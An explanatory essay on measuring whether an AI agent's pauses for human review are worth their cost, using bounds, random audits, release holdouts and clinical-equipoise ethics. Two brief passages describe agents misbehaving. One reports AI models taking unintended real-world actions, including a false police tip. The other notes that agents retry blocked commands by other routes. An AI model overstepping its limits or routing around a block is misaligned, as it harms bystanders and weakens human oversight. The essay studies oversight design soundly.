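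Many agents have no cut-off to study. When a language model decides for itself whether to ask for approval, the log contains its question but no score, and the method needs at least a ranking of the cases. A developer could ask the model to state its confidence before each action, but this helps only if the stated confidence determines whether the model pauses. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident yet quick to escalate, which suggests that stated confidence often doesn't determine this. The method works better where a fixed rule or a separate scoring model decides which actions to hold, as long as someone stores the scores.

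### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on similar reviewers or neighboring scores can consider every possible value of the hidden outcomes. In version A, 35 of the 970 approved actions did harm, and 30 refused actions never ran. The harmful share of the 1,000 paused actions must therefore be between 3.5 percent, if all 30 refused actions were harmless, and 6.5 percent, if all 30 were harmful. In version B, all 1,000 outcomes are hidden, so the share could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

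The range for version A is narrow, and it shows that a perfect reviewer would be worth paying for, because even its lower end, 3.5 percent, is well above the break-even risk of 1 percent. It doesn't show whether the actual reviewer is worth paying for. Her 1,000 reviews cost $5,000, so she has to stop at least 10 harmful actions to break even. She refused 30 actions, and the bounds allow any number of those, from 0 to 30, to have been harmful.

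Bounds on a new rule can be narrower because, as D'Amour shows, their width depends on the cases that people refused but the new rule would approve. If the new rule would also refuse 20 of the 30 actions that people refused, only the unknown outcomes of the other 10 affect the bounds, and the uncertainty about harm shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.

Randomly assigning requests to reviewers also helps to bound the share that are harmful. The lenient reviewer in the table above approved 150 harmful actions and refused 60 requests out of 4,000, so between 3.75 and 5.25 percent of her requests were harmful. Because she received a random sample, the same range applies to all reviewers' requests, apart from sampling error.

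D'Amour also explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues on combining the records of different decision-makers. Suppose a hasty reviewer and a careful one each answer 4,000 requests, assigned at random. The hasty reviewer approves 150 harmful actions and 3,750 harmless ones, so at least 150 in 4,000 are harmful. The careful reviewer approves 100 harmful actions and 3,780 harmless ones, so at least 3,780 in 4,000 are harmless and at most 220 are harmful. Together, their records put the harmful share between 3.75 and 5.5 percent. With only the hasty reviewer's records, the share could be as high as 6.25 percent, and with only the careful reviewer's, it could be as low as 2.5 percent. Combining records improves on contraction, which relies only on the most lenient decision-maker.

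### Limits on what the records leave out

Worst-case bounds allow for implausible possibilities, such as a reviewer who correctly refuses 30 actions but approves 35 others that should have been refused. An evaluator can exclude some of these by stating a limit on how much refused actions could differ from approved ones that look the same in the records. The table shows the highest values that each limit allows for version A, assuming that refused actions were at least as risky as approved ones.

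| Refused actions were at most | Harmful actions among the 30 refused | Harmful share of all pauses | Net value of the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| As risky as approved ones | 1.1 | 3.6% | −$4,459 |
| 5 times as risky | 5.4 | 4.0% | −$2,294 |
| 10 times as risky | 10.8 | 4.6% | +$412 |
| No limit | 30 | 6.5% | +$10,000 |

The reviews save more money than they cost only if the refused actions were more than about nine times as risky as the approved ones. Asking whether they were is far more useful than asking how many of the 30 were harmful, because people who know the work can give reasons for their answer. They might start from the recorded factors. If approved deletions did harm three times as often as other approved actions, they can ask whether something the reviewer noticed but nobody recorded could plausibly matter three times as much as whether an action is a deletion. The true ratio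 in the example is 4.6, so an evaluator who assumed it was at most 5 would correctly conclude that the reviews lose money.

A limit that is too tight gives false confidence. In version B, 0.5 percent of the actions that ran did harm. An evaluator who assumed that paused actions were at most five times as risky would estimate that 5 to 25 of them were harmful, when the true number is 40. A limit of ten times gives 5 to 50. Even this wide range is enough to settle some decisions. If stopping a harmless action costs less than about $2.50, the pauses are worthwhile anywhere in the range, and if it costs more than about $26, they are not worthwhile anywhere in it. A mistaken block that leads to one quick retry would probably cost less than $2.50.

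Based on the bail records, letting an algorithm choose whom to release would reduce missed hearings even under the most extreme assumption about jailed defendants. If they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, the algorithm would cut missed hearings by 24.7 percent without jailing more people. If everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss a hearing, it would still achieve 58 percent of that reduction, because most of its advantage came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released and whose outcomes were on record.

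A single figure requires stronger assumptions than a range. When the decision-maker saw information that the records lack, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only ranges, and only for certain ways of counting errors. Its single figures require versions of ignorability and overlap, as off-policy evaluation does. Ignorability fails if a reviewer refuses a deletion because of an unrecorded remark, and an agent that always pauses violates overlap.

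### Alibaba's customer-service experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a real agent that hands over to people. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer-service workers on its shopping platform Taobao into two groups. One group of 302 supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems, and dealt with all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent.

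Because Alibaba assigned the workers at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence of the whole arrangement's effect. For chats the agent was eligible to handle, the arrangement shortened conversations by about 15 percent but lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week did not change significantly, although it rose in a second analysis that used hourly data. For chats that only people could handle, ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers with an agent switched away from those customers less often.

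The escalations were not random, however. A monitoring algorithm passed a chat to the worker when the problem exceeded the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional one). Workers could also step in on their own initiative. To study these groups, Wang and colleagues used 12 characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker to match each of the 11,069 chats the agent had started to a similar chat from the other group of workers.

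| What happened | Chats | Difference in length | Difference in rating | Difference in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +21% | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | −0.86 | −0.6 points (not significant) |

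The table gives lengths converted from the logarithmic scale used in the analysis. The paper presents the logarithmic figures as percentages without converting them, so the chats without escalation appear 64.6 percent shorter instead of 48 percent shorter.

The table compares escalated chats with matched chats in which a person handled a similar problem from the start. It therefore can't establish that technical escalations work and emotional ones fail, because that depends on how the same chats would have gone if the agent had carried on alone, which can't be observed. An emotional escalation could raise a customer's rating from 1 to 2 and still look like a failure next to a chat in which nothing went wrong.

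The matching also does not account well for frustration that develops during a chat. Alibaba's algorithm selected chats for emotional escalation because the customer was already unhappy. The matched customers had similar problems, but many of them would probably never have become frustrated. Some of the 0.93-point gap therefore comes from differences between the customers rather than from anything the agent or the worker did.

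The four rating differences, weighted by the number of chats, average −0.45, close to the −0.41 from the randomized comparison. This suggests that the matching is about right overall, but it does not confirm how the decline divides among the four groups. About two-thirds of the decline comes from chats without any escalation. Those customers did not come back more often than customers helped by a person, so Wang and colleagues attribute their lower ratings to how the agent communicated. If they are right, the low ratings are weak evidence that the agent should have escalated more.

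The researchers also argue that early intervention matters. Emotional escalations came late in the chat, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages (8.9 on average, compared with 10.0 after technical escalations) and offered fewer solutions. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, they usually did so earlier, and ratings fell less. The argument is plausible, but workers may have picked chats they thought they could rescue. Workers' smaller share of the conversation after emotional escalations, 43 percent compared with 65 percent, is also partly a result of their arriving late.

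Alibaba's records might support a better estimate. Its routing system assigned chats without regard to how workers were performing at the time, so workers who readily step in and those who seldom do should have received similar chats. Comparing all of their chats, escalated or not, would better estimate the effect of stepping in more often, as long as those who step in readily were not also better at solving problems. If the monitoring algorithm uses a score with a fixed cut-off, comparing chats just above and just below it would give another estimate.

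### Fairness and cost

These methods expose nobody to additional harm, but differences between reviewers are unfair because two customers with identical claims can get different answers depending on who opens the request. Training reviewers to agree would remove much of that unfairness, along with the variation that the estimates depend on. A company that delayed the training to keep its data useful would be experimenting on its customers.

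Errors can also be more common for some groups than others, which an average doesn't show. Palomba and colleagues found that deferring X-rays to doctors raised accuracy for male patients by up to 26 percentage points, but the gain for female patients was smaller and could not be distinguished from zero. In New York, Arnold and colleagues found that an algorithm with no information about race recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Looking only at released defendants would have understated the gap by 1.2 points. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) then used the differences between judges to correct the predictions, which removed the disparity and made them more accurate. A company could use the same approach to check whether its agent holds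 up refunds more often for some customers than for others with the same risk of fraud.

The calculations take little work, but random assignment can lower the catch rate because requests go to reviewers regardless of what they know. A developer who would recognize her own branch in a list of deletions may never see the request. Assigning requests at random only among people who know the project would limit the damage, though a small team may have just one such person. Regression discontinuity doesn't change how reviews are done and needs only a stored score for every action, including those that ran. A company has to start storing the scores before it needs them, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a score once the model that produced it has changed.

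## Randomized audit holdouts

Comparing reviewers, or cases near a cut-off, relies on differences that arose for other reasons, but a company can also create the differences on purpose. In a release holdout, it measures excess pauses by taking a random sample of the actions the agent would have paused, letting them run, and counting how many do harm. In a review holdout, it measures missed pauses by taking a random sample of the actions that would have run without a review and either sending them to a reviewer first or having an expert audit them afterwards.

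Because the sample is random, it differs from the remaining actions only by chance, even in ways nobody recorded. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to assume anything about what the agent or the reviewers noticed.

### Reviewing a sample of what ran

A review holdout exposes nobody to new harm from the agent, because the actions in it would have run anyway and a review can only stop some of them or find the damage sooner. It does take reviewers' time and cause some delay, and reviewers occasionally refuse an action they should have approved.

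Tax authorities have long used random audits. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) supplements its ordinary audits with a random sample of individual returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. The IRS groups returns by features such as reported income and self-employment, then draws at random from each group. The first sample, for tax year 2001, had about 45,000 returns, but shrinking budgets have since reduced it to about 4,000. Predictive models now help choose the sample, and only 1,500 of the returns come from a draw that could select any return. The IRS picks the other 2,500 because an audit is likely to change the tax owed by a large amount.

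Random selection doesn't help with problems that the auditors miss. For 2014 to 2016, examiners found that individuals had underreported their income tax by $145 billion a year. The IRS raised this to $278 billion after comparing examiners and estimating what the best of them would have found. The true figure could be higher if some evasion escapes every examiner, or lower if examiners sometimes see evasion where there is none. GAO also reports a pilot in which two groups of examiners looked at the same returns from very wealthy taxpayers and generally identified different problems.

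Auditors can also miss harmful actions by an agent. If they find only half of the harmful actions in a sample, the evaluator has to double the count. An audit after an action should miss less than a review before it, because the auditor can see what the action did. But the audit doesn't measure what share of harmful actions reviewers catch beforehand.

In the worked example, the 9,000 actions that ran included 200 missed pauses, each with an 11.5 percent risk of harm. Reviewing a random 5 percent of these actions would cost $2,250. The 450 reviewed actions would include about 10 missed pauses and about two harmful actions, too few to show which kind of action is the problem. Sampling separately from different groups of actions works better, as it does for the IRS. If the company suspects deletions of recently changed branches, and these are in fact the 200 missed pauses, it could review 100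 of them and 350 other actions for the same price. It would expect to find 11 or 12 harmful actions among the suspected deletions and about one among the rest. The other 350 are still worth reviewing in case the suspicion is wrong.

A company can also audit too much. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) simulated random audits on public fraud records. Software could approve payments by itself only where the audits showed an error rate below a set limit, and people reviewed the rest. On a set of online purchases, auditing 5 percent of payments left people with 27.0 percent of all payments to review, including the audits. Auditing 10 percent reduced this to 23.2 percent because the software could approve more payments. Auditing 30 percent raised it to 37.6 percent because the audits added more work than they saved.

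### Released payments at Stripe

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, used a release holdout to evaluate its fraud detection. Manapat explained the method in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, using the example of a system that scores each payment for fraud and blocks those above 50. The company can't see which blocked payments were fraudulent. It also has trouble training the next model because the old one has removed much of the fraud from the data. Manapat attributed a retrained model's much worse performance to this missing data, though people tend to suspect that criminals have changed their methods.

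The simplest remedy was to let through a random 5 percent of the payments that the system would have blocked. In Manapat's hypothetical example, 100,000 payments score above 50, the company releases 5,000 of them, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20, so about 80,000 are fraudulent and one in five blocks is a mistake. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50, so the system identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89 percent.

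A better version lowers the chance of release as the score rises. Releasing a payment that scores 51 is informative because it could easily be legitimate, while releasing one that scores 100 costs money and teaches the company little because it is almost certainly fraud. Manapat compared this to a monthly budget, say $10,000 of deliberately accepted fraud, which the company should spend mostly on payments just above the threshold.

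For every payment, the system logs the score, the chance of release, the original decision and the actual one. The outcome arrives later. The table follows Manapat's example.

| Score | Chance of being allowed | Original decision | Actual decision | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Allow | Allow | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 100% | Allow | Allow | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 30% | Block | Block | Unknown | None |
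| 65 | 20% | Block | Allow | Fraud | 5 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | Block | Allow | Legitimate | 4 |

Each payment's weight is 1 divided by its chance of being allowed (inverse propensity weighting). The payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so 56 percent of blocks at that threshold are correct. Those blocks catch 5 of the 6 units of fraud, or 83 percent. With a threshold of 62, the system would still catch 83 percent, and every block would be correct. Four known outcomes are far too few for a real decision, but a company can use a long table of this kind to assess any number of thresholds and new models, while an A/B test can compare only the versions the company runs.

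When Stripe first tracked these figures over a moving 90-day window, they jumped suddenly. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release has a weight of 10,000, so a single one could shift the whole estimate when it entered or left the window. A company with few records therefore can't get a stable estimate if the chance of release is very low.

Fraud teams today differ in whether they release anything. In *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection*, Krutikov, Kiriukhin and colleagues (2024) at the travel site Booking.com describe a random "Control Group" of all traffic as the usual remedy for biased data. They warn that assumptions about missing outcomes can add further bias, and note that labeling the sample is a significant extra cost.

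eBay has tried the cheaper route of inferring the missing outcomes. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, had 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones without. A language model wrote a rule that judged the blocked payments mainly by a newer model's risk scores, and the researchers used it to train a new blocking system. On later payments, the share of blocked money that was really fraudulent was 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points higher than with a system trained only on approved payments. But calculating that share requires known outcomes, so the comparison can't show whether the rule was right about payments that eBay had blocked. *SR-Fraud* (2026) has the same gap, because it tests a fraud-detecting agent on 16,140 payments that earlier checks had already allowed.

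### Marginal loans in South Africa

Lenders face the same problem with rejected applicants. In 2004, the managers of a South African lender suspected that their branch staff were turning down too many people, and agreed to an experiment. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007), an early version of an article published in 2010, describes this experiment. Loan officers in eight branches divided the new applicants they rejected into 705 clearly bad risks, who had no chance of approval, and 787 marginal ones. A computer then told the officers to approve some of the marginal applicants at random, with a 50 percent chance for those with better credit scores and 25 percent for the rest.

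The computer selected 325 applicants, but the officers lent to only 53 percent of them. Part of the branch managers' pay depended on how well loans performed, so the staff had reason to be cautious. The 172 loans seem to have been profitable, though much less so than the lender's ordinary loans. The officers probably passed over the applicants who worried them most, so the borrowers were not a random sample of the marginal applicants. The result applies only to the marginal loans that staff could be persuaded to make, and not to the 705 applicants they had ruled out.

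To measure the effect on applicants, Karlan and Zinman compared everyone the computer had selected with everyone it had not, whether or not they received a loan, which kept the comparison random despite the officers' choices. Six to twelve months later, the selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and their households were 6 points less likely to have gone hungry recently. They also reported somewhat more stress, though the evidence for that was weaker. The rejections had therefore hurt applicants in ways that never appeared in the lender's accounts. Excess pauses can hurt an agent's users in a similar way.

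Software can carry out an agent's released actions automatically, which avoids the problem of reluctant loan officers. If a person can still stop a released action, the evaluator should follow the South African example and compare actions by the group they were randomly assigned to, even if someone later stopped them.

### How many releases are enough

In version B of the worked example, 50 random releases with two harms gave the correct risk estimate of 4 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent. It includes the break-even risks for both a perfect reviewer (1 percent) and the weaker reviewer from version A (8 percent), so the company can't tell whether either would be worth paying for. With 200 releases and eight harms, the interval would narrow to about 1.7 to 7.7 percent. The company could then conclude that, on average, a perfect reviewer would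 be worth the cost and the weaker one would not.

If no released action does harm, the upper limit on the risk is

1 − δ^(1/n),

where n is the number of releases and δ is the accepted chance of error, here 5 percent. Deng uses this formula to plan audits. After 300 releases without harm, the limit is about 1 percent. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ n, so showing that the risk is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 releases without harm.

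A perfect record is also unlikely, even for actions that are safe enough to run. The 500 least risky paused actions in the example have a risk of 0.6 percent. If the company released 300 of them, the chance of seeing no harm would be about 16 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that their risk is below 1 percent, it would need to release about 3,300, which would take more than six months even if it released every one.

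The expected damage from releasing a paused action is its risk multiplied by $500. The average paused action has a risk of 4 percent and costs $20 to release, so the sample of 50 costs $1,000 and the sample of 200 costs $4,000. The table shows how many releases $1,000 covers in each band of paused actions.

| Risk of harm | Expected damage per release | Releases for $1,000 | 95% interval if two do harm |
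|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | $70 | 14 | 1.8% to 43% |
| 3% | $15 | 67 | 0.4% to 10% |
| 0.6% | $3 | 333 | 0.1% to 2.2% |

The same budget allows about two harmful actions in every band, but it gives a much narrower interval where the risk is low. If the break-even risk is 1 percent, the low-risk band is also where the estimate matters most. Hardly anyone would stop pausing before the actions at 14 percent, so spending $70 per release to learn more about them is unlikely to change any decision. Releases close to the threshold may even save money. If stopping a harmless action costs $5 in lost work, each release at 0.6 percent saves about $2 on average.

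The best sample depends on the question, though. An evaluator who only wants to estimate how many harms the pauses prevented in total does about as well by giving every paused action the same chance of release, because releasing riskier actions is likely to do more harm, but those actions also add more to the uncertainty about the total. Releasing mostly actions near the threshold is better for deciding whether to move it.

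In practice, the company doesn't know the true risk in each band beforehand. If it releases only actions that its scores rate as nearly safe, it will never find out whether the scores are wrong about the others. It can guard against this by giving actions with higher risk scores a small chance of release, except where the possible harm is too serious to allow even rarely.

### Linked actions, late harm and adaptation

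When an agent can't run a command, it often tries another way to do the same thing. If each attempt had a separate 5 percent chance of release, an agent that tried ten times would get through about 40 percent of the time. Fraudsters also retry a card after a refusal, so Manapat recommended deciding once per payment session whether to allow or block every attempt in it. For an agent, the natural equivalent is to make one decision for the whole task.

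The evaluator also has to count tasks when calculating the uncertainty. Suppose 50 released actions come from 10 tasks, and the five actions in each task are either all harmful or all harmless. The 50 actions then provide no more information about the rate of harm than one action from each task would.

Releasing every paused action in a task tests an agent that never pauses, which is a bigger change than most companies want to make. They can instead assign whole tasks at random to the current threshold or a slightly higher one and compare the total losses, including any that a release causes later. But most tasks will go the same way under both thresholds, so a company may need a great many tasks to see a difference.

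Some harm surfaces long after the action. In Manapat's example, Stripe waits about 60 days for cardholders to dispute payments before it uses the data, and that may be too short for other kinds of abuse. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) followed up 20 randomly chosen accounts that a detection method had flagged but the platform had not yet labeled as fraudulent. About 15 months later, the platform had deactivated all 20. An evaluator who relied on the original labels would have counted every one as a false alarm. If only half of the harms have surfaced by the time of the count, 300 releases without a known harm put the upper limit on the risk near 2 percent, not 1 percent.

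Waiting longer makes the count more complete but the evidence older. Deng proved that past audits can't guarantee anything about the present risk unless one assumes a limit on how fast the risk can change. Deng's method therefore adds to the estimate the largest plausible change per day multiplied by the average age of the evidence in days. In one case, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15 days put the error rate below 1.91 percent, against a permitted limit of 2 percent. Those audits show that the current rate is within the limit only if it can't have risen by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day.

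People may also change their behavior once they know about a holdout. An attacker who learns that one blocked request in 20 gets through has a reason to send more. Drawing once per account and keeping the result removes the benefit of retrying from that account. Users who know their agent is running without its usual pauses may watch it more closely and undo any damage, so the released actions look safer than they would be under a permanent change. The South African lender avoided this by not telling applicants about the experiment, which raises a question of consent.

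Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the harmful actions in a review holdout than among paused actions, because harm is rarer in the holdout.

### When a new version replaces the agent

An agent may be replaced before a six-month trial of it ends. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows what a finished trial can still reveal about an updated model. In its main example, a trial randomly assigns hospitals to use either a model that alerts doctors to patients in danger or no model. The hospitals then want to switch to a version that was not in the trial.

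A patient's outcome in their analysis depends on the patient's condition, on whether the model raises an alert, and on how well the model performs overall, because doctors pay less attention to a model that often raises false alarms. They assume that an alert from a better model leads to an outcome at least as good as the same alert from a worse one. They also assume that when a model raises no alert, its overall performance makes no difference. Under these assumptions, the trial sets limits on the new model's results, one group of patients at a time:

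- If the new model raises no alert, the results of any trial model that also raised none, or of the hospitals without a model, apply directly.
- If the new model raises an alert and a trial model did too, the trial results apply directly when the two models perform equally well. They are a lower limit if the trial model was worse and an upper limit if it was better.
- If nothing in the trial treated such patients as the new model would, their outcomes could be anything from the worst possible to the best possible.

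Adding up the groups gives a range for the new model. Chen and Oberst proved that nobody can narrow this range without further assumptions.

They recommend including several different models in the trial, and a simulation with four groups of patients shows why. One trial model raised alerts for the second group and another for the third and fourth, so together they covered the alerts of a new model that raised them for all three groups. Even the lower limit of the new model's range was better than the results of anything in the trial. Another new model predicted the disease more accurately (62.5 percent compared with 47.5 percent), but fewer of its patients survived (48 percent compared with 71 percent). Half of its alerts were for the sickest patients, whom an alert hardly helped. Using several models also helps check the assumptions. If patients do worse with the better model when both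 models raise the same alert, the assumption about performance is false.

An agent's pause is like an alert, because reviewers probably take pauses more seriously when few are needless. An action that runs without a pause is like no alert. Suppose the company in version B released actions from the 0.6 and 3 percent bands but none from the 14 percent band, and is now considering a rule that would run all 500 actions at 0.6 percent and 50 of those at 14 percent. If the trial estimated the risk of the 500 correctly, they will cause about $1,500 of damage a month. All of the uncertainty comes from the other 50, which could cause anything from nothing to $25,000 because the company never released actions of that kind. The total is therefore between $1,500 and $26,500, and the true expected figure is $5,000.

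The comparison with hospitals doesn't hold if the update changes the agent itself. A new alert model is applied to the same patients as the old one, but a new agent may propose different actions, such as archiving branches that the old one would have deleted. The limits from the old trial are then based on a mix of actions that no longer exists. They carry over best when a separate check decides which actions to pause and the company updates only that check.

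## When it is acceptable to let a flagged action run

A release holdout will let through a few harmful actions that a pause could have stopped, and the company owes the people they hurt a justification. One justification rests on four premises:

1. It is truly uncertain whether the pause is needed.
2. Everyone the action could harm has agreed to the risk, or the risk to them is minimal.
3. The damage has an upper limit, and somebody can undo it or make it good.
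4. No safer method would answer the question.

Suppose a coding agent proposes to edit a duplicate of a file, in a project that keeps every earlier version. The user owns the file, has agreed to the test and can undo the edit in a minute. But the company could learn the same thing by making the edit in a throwaway copy of the project, so it doesn't need to let the flagged action run.

A customer-service agent is about to refund $400 before the returned goods have arrived. Only the company that chose to run the test can lose money, and it can lose at most $400, though it may never get that back. A simulation can't show whether the goods will arrive, because that depends on what a real customer does. The refund is a good candidate to let run if the company's staff disagree about how many such customers would keep both the goods and the money.

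If an agent pauses before emailing a stranger on a user's behalf, releasing the email would be wrong even if nobody knew whether the pause was needed. The stranger hasn't agreed to anything, and the user can't reliably recall the email. If it contains a false accusation or somebody's medical details, the damage isn't capped at a fixed sum. A person could also discover much of the possible harm by reading the draft.

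### Equipoise

Doctors who run clinical trials have a similar problem, because some of their patients will get a treatment that turns out to be worse. Medical ethics permits this only under equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) distinguishes two versions of this requirement.

Under theoretical equipoise, the evidence for the two treatments is exactly balanced, so even a hunch can upset it. Hardly any trial could meet this standard, since researchers usually start one because they have some reason to think the new treatment is better. Under clinical equipoise, the expert community disagrees or is undecided. A doctor may strongly prefer one treatment and still run the trial, as long as she recognizes that competent colleagues prefer the other. Freedman argued that a preference has no special authority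 if the evidence for it wouldn't convince those colleagues. Whether a patient sees a doctor with that preference is also largely a matter of chance.

Freedman set two conditions for an ethical trial. Clinical equipoise must exist at the start, and the design must make it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will end the disagreement.

For an agent's pauses, the disagreement has to be about whether pausing is worth its cost. Uncertainty about whether a particular action will do harm is not enough, because it exists at almost any level of risk. In the worked example, an evaluator who expects 14 percent of a group of actions to do harm has no real uncertainty about whether to pause, because pausing breaks even at a 1 percent risk with a perfect reviewer. Even in version B, where a pause ends the action, letting these actions run would be better only if stopping a harmless one cost more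 than about $81.

The 3 percent band is less clear-cut. Whether those pauses are worthwhile depends on the catch rate, which is how often the reviewer stops a bad action, and people who disagree about that rate will disagree about the pauses. Letting a flagged action run can't settle the disagreement, because no reviewer handles that action. Evaluators can measure the catch rate without any risk by planting commands for the reviewer to check.

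If the true risk is 0.6 percent, experts could reasonably disagree about it, because the evaluator doesn't know the figure beforehand and the evidence may fit both 0.3 percent, where pausing is wasteful, and 2 percent, where it is worthwhile. A release holdout can settle the disagreement, but it may need 3,300 releases, which at the true risk would cause about 20 harmful actions and $10,000 of damage. A holdout of 50 releases would do far less damage but would fail Freedman's second condition, because it would expose people to risk with little chance of settling the disagreement.

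Freedman's standard is harder to apply to agents than to medicine because there is no established profession whose disagreement counts. The people who know an agent best often work for the company that sells it, and they may all prefer fewer pauses for the same commercial reason. The company should therefore ask people with other interests, such as security staff, reviewers and the customers who have to repair the damage. If none of them thinks a group of actions is safe enough to run, there is no equipoise, even if the company is optimistic.

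### People who never agreed

When an agent acts without review, its user may get the benefit while somebody else takes the risk, unlike in most clinical trials, where the patient who takes the risk may also benefit. Suppose, as before, that a bad deletion costs the user $100 and a colleague $400. If the risk of a bad deletion is 0.6 percent, skipping a $5 review saves the user $4.40 on average, after allowing for her own possible loss. The colleague loses $2.40 on average and gains nothing. Letting the deletion run saves $2 overall, so an evaluator who counts only the total could call it fair even though the colleague bears a loss for the user's convenience.

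The best justification for exposing the colleague to a flagged action is that it adds very little risk. The actions this agent already runs without asking have an average risk of 0.5 percent, so a flagged action with a 0.6 percent risk is hardly more dangerous to her than the agent's ordinary work. This justification fails for an action with a 14 percent risk. It also assumes that she has accepted the ordinary work, which is plausible if she and the user share an employer who told its staff about the agent.

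A stranger has no such relationship with the company. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, including a false tip to a police site that took two months to detect and report. A company can't ask strangers for consent beforehand because it doesn't know who they will be. Its only option is to exclude actions that reach them from the holdout.

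People who approve prompts by reflex may accept a holdout the same way, so a sentence in the terms of service is poor evidence that they understood it. Asking properly can change the results, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and the request may itself change how people behave. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) discusses this for companies that ask users to let them train AI on their data. In a release holdout, the company can keep the comparison fair by drawing its random sample from those who agreed. The result then applies to people like them, who may be more careful about backups than other users.

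Freedman thought patients have the right to refuse to join a trial, even if their only reason is that they trust their own doctor's judgment over the profession's. A user who wants to keep every pause should have the same right, even if the evaluator is fairly sure the pauses are wasting the user's time.

### The cost of leaving a rule untested

Needless pauses also hurt people, just as the South African lender's rejections hurt applicants. For example, a customer might wait a week for a legitimate refund.

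Companies also change their agents' rules all the time without asking anyone. If the company in version B stopped pausing before all 500 actions in the 0.6 percent band, it would cause about three harmful actions a month, compared with about one every three months if it released only a random tenth of them. This holdout exposes fewer people and lets the company measure what the change does. After a general change, it could only compare this month with last month, when the agent may have had different work.

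Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, give an example from education. The publisher Pearson gave students at different schools one of three versions of its software. Two showed encouraging messages, and the third, like Pearson's earlier software, showed none. The public criticized the experiment, although apparently nobody had objected to the earlier software. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so adding encouragement for everyone would have made the product worse without Pearson finding out.

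This is a strong argument against dropping a pause untested. It is weaker when a company would otherwise keep the pause, because the holdout then adds a risk that nobody would have faced. The company has to weigh that risk against the burden of needless pauses. The argument also gives little justification for putting strangers at risk, since they rarely gain from a faster agent.

### What the public objects to

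Meyer and colleagues tested whether people object to an experiment even when they accept each option it compares. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, each person read a short fictional story and rated a decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The researchers randomly assigned each person a decision to give everyone option A, give everyone option B, or compare the two in an experiment.

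In one story, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Printing it on their badges scored 3.93 on average and hanging it on posters scored 4.35, but an experiment comparing the two scored only 2.74. In another, 19.4 percent of participants objected to each of two ways of encouraging employees to save for retirement, and 36.8 percent objected to an experiment. Health workers reacted to the medical stories much as the public did. The researchers analyzed written comments from four studies, where 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 percent made that complaint when the decision applied to everyone, although nobody had asked for consent then either.

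*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion. In its six studies, people who accepted every policy in an experiment also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, though less strongly than the policy itself.

The same researchers explained the disagreement in a blog post, *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019), with an example about desserts. If 30 percent of guests can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts, each dessert is a problem for 30 percent of them, but serving the two at random is a problem for 60 percent, even though none of them dislikes experiments. The retirement result fits this explanation, because if different people objected to each option, up to 38.8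 percent would have a reason to object to the experiment. The researchers also reanalyzed seven of Meyer and colleagues' stories, using new data to estimate how one person's ratings of two policies are related. The experiments scored 3.48 on average, close to the estimated 3.44 for each person's less acceptable policy.

That reanalysis had to estimate what one person would think of both policies. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, avoided this by asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five stories, the experiment scored lower than people's own less preferred policy. Across all five, 24 percent objected to the experiment but to neither policy. Opinion was divided, though, with 44 percent ranking the experiment worst and 37 percent ranking it best.

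Later work has not settled how general the effect is. Mazar and colleagues replicated an original study but found no consistent effect in six variations of it, and concluded that the aversion doesn't generalize. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the variations changed too many things at once to show why the results differed.

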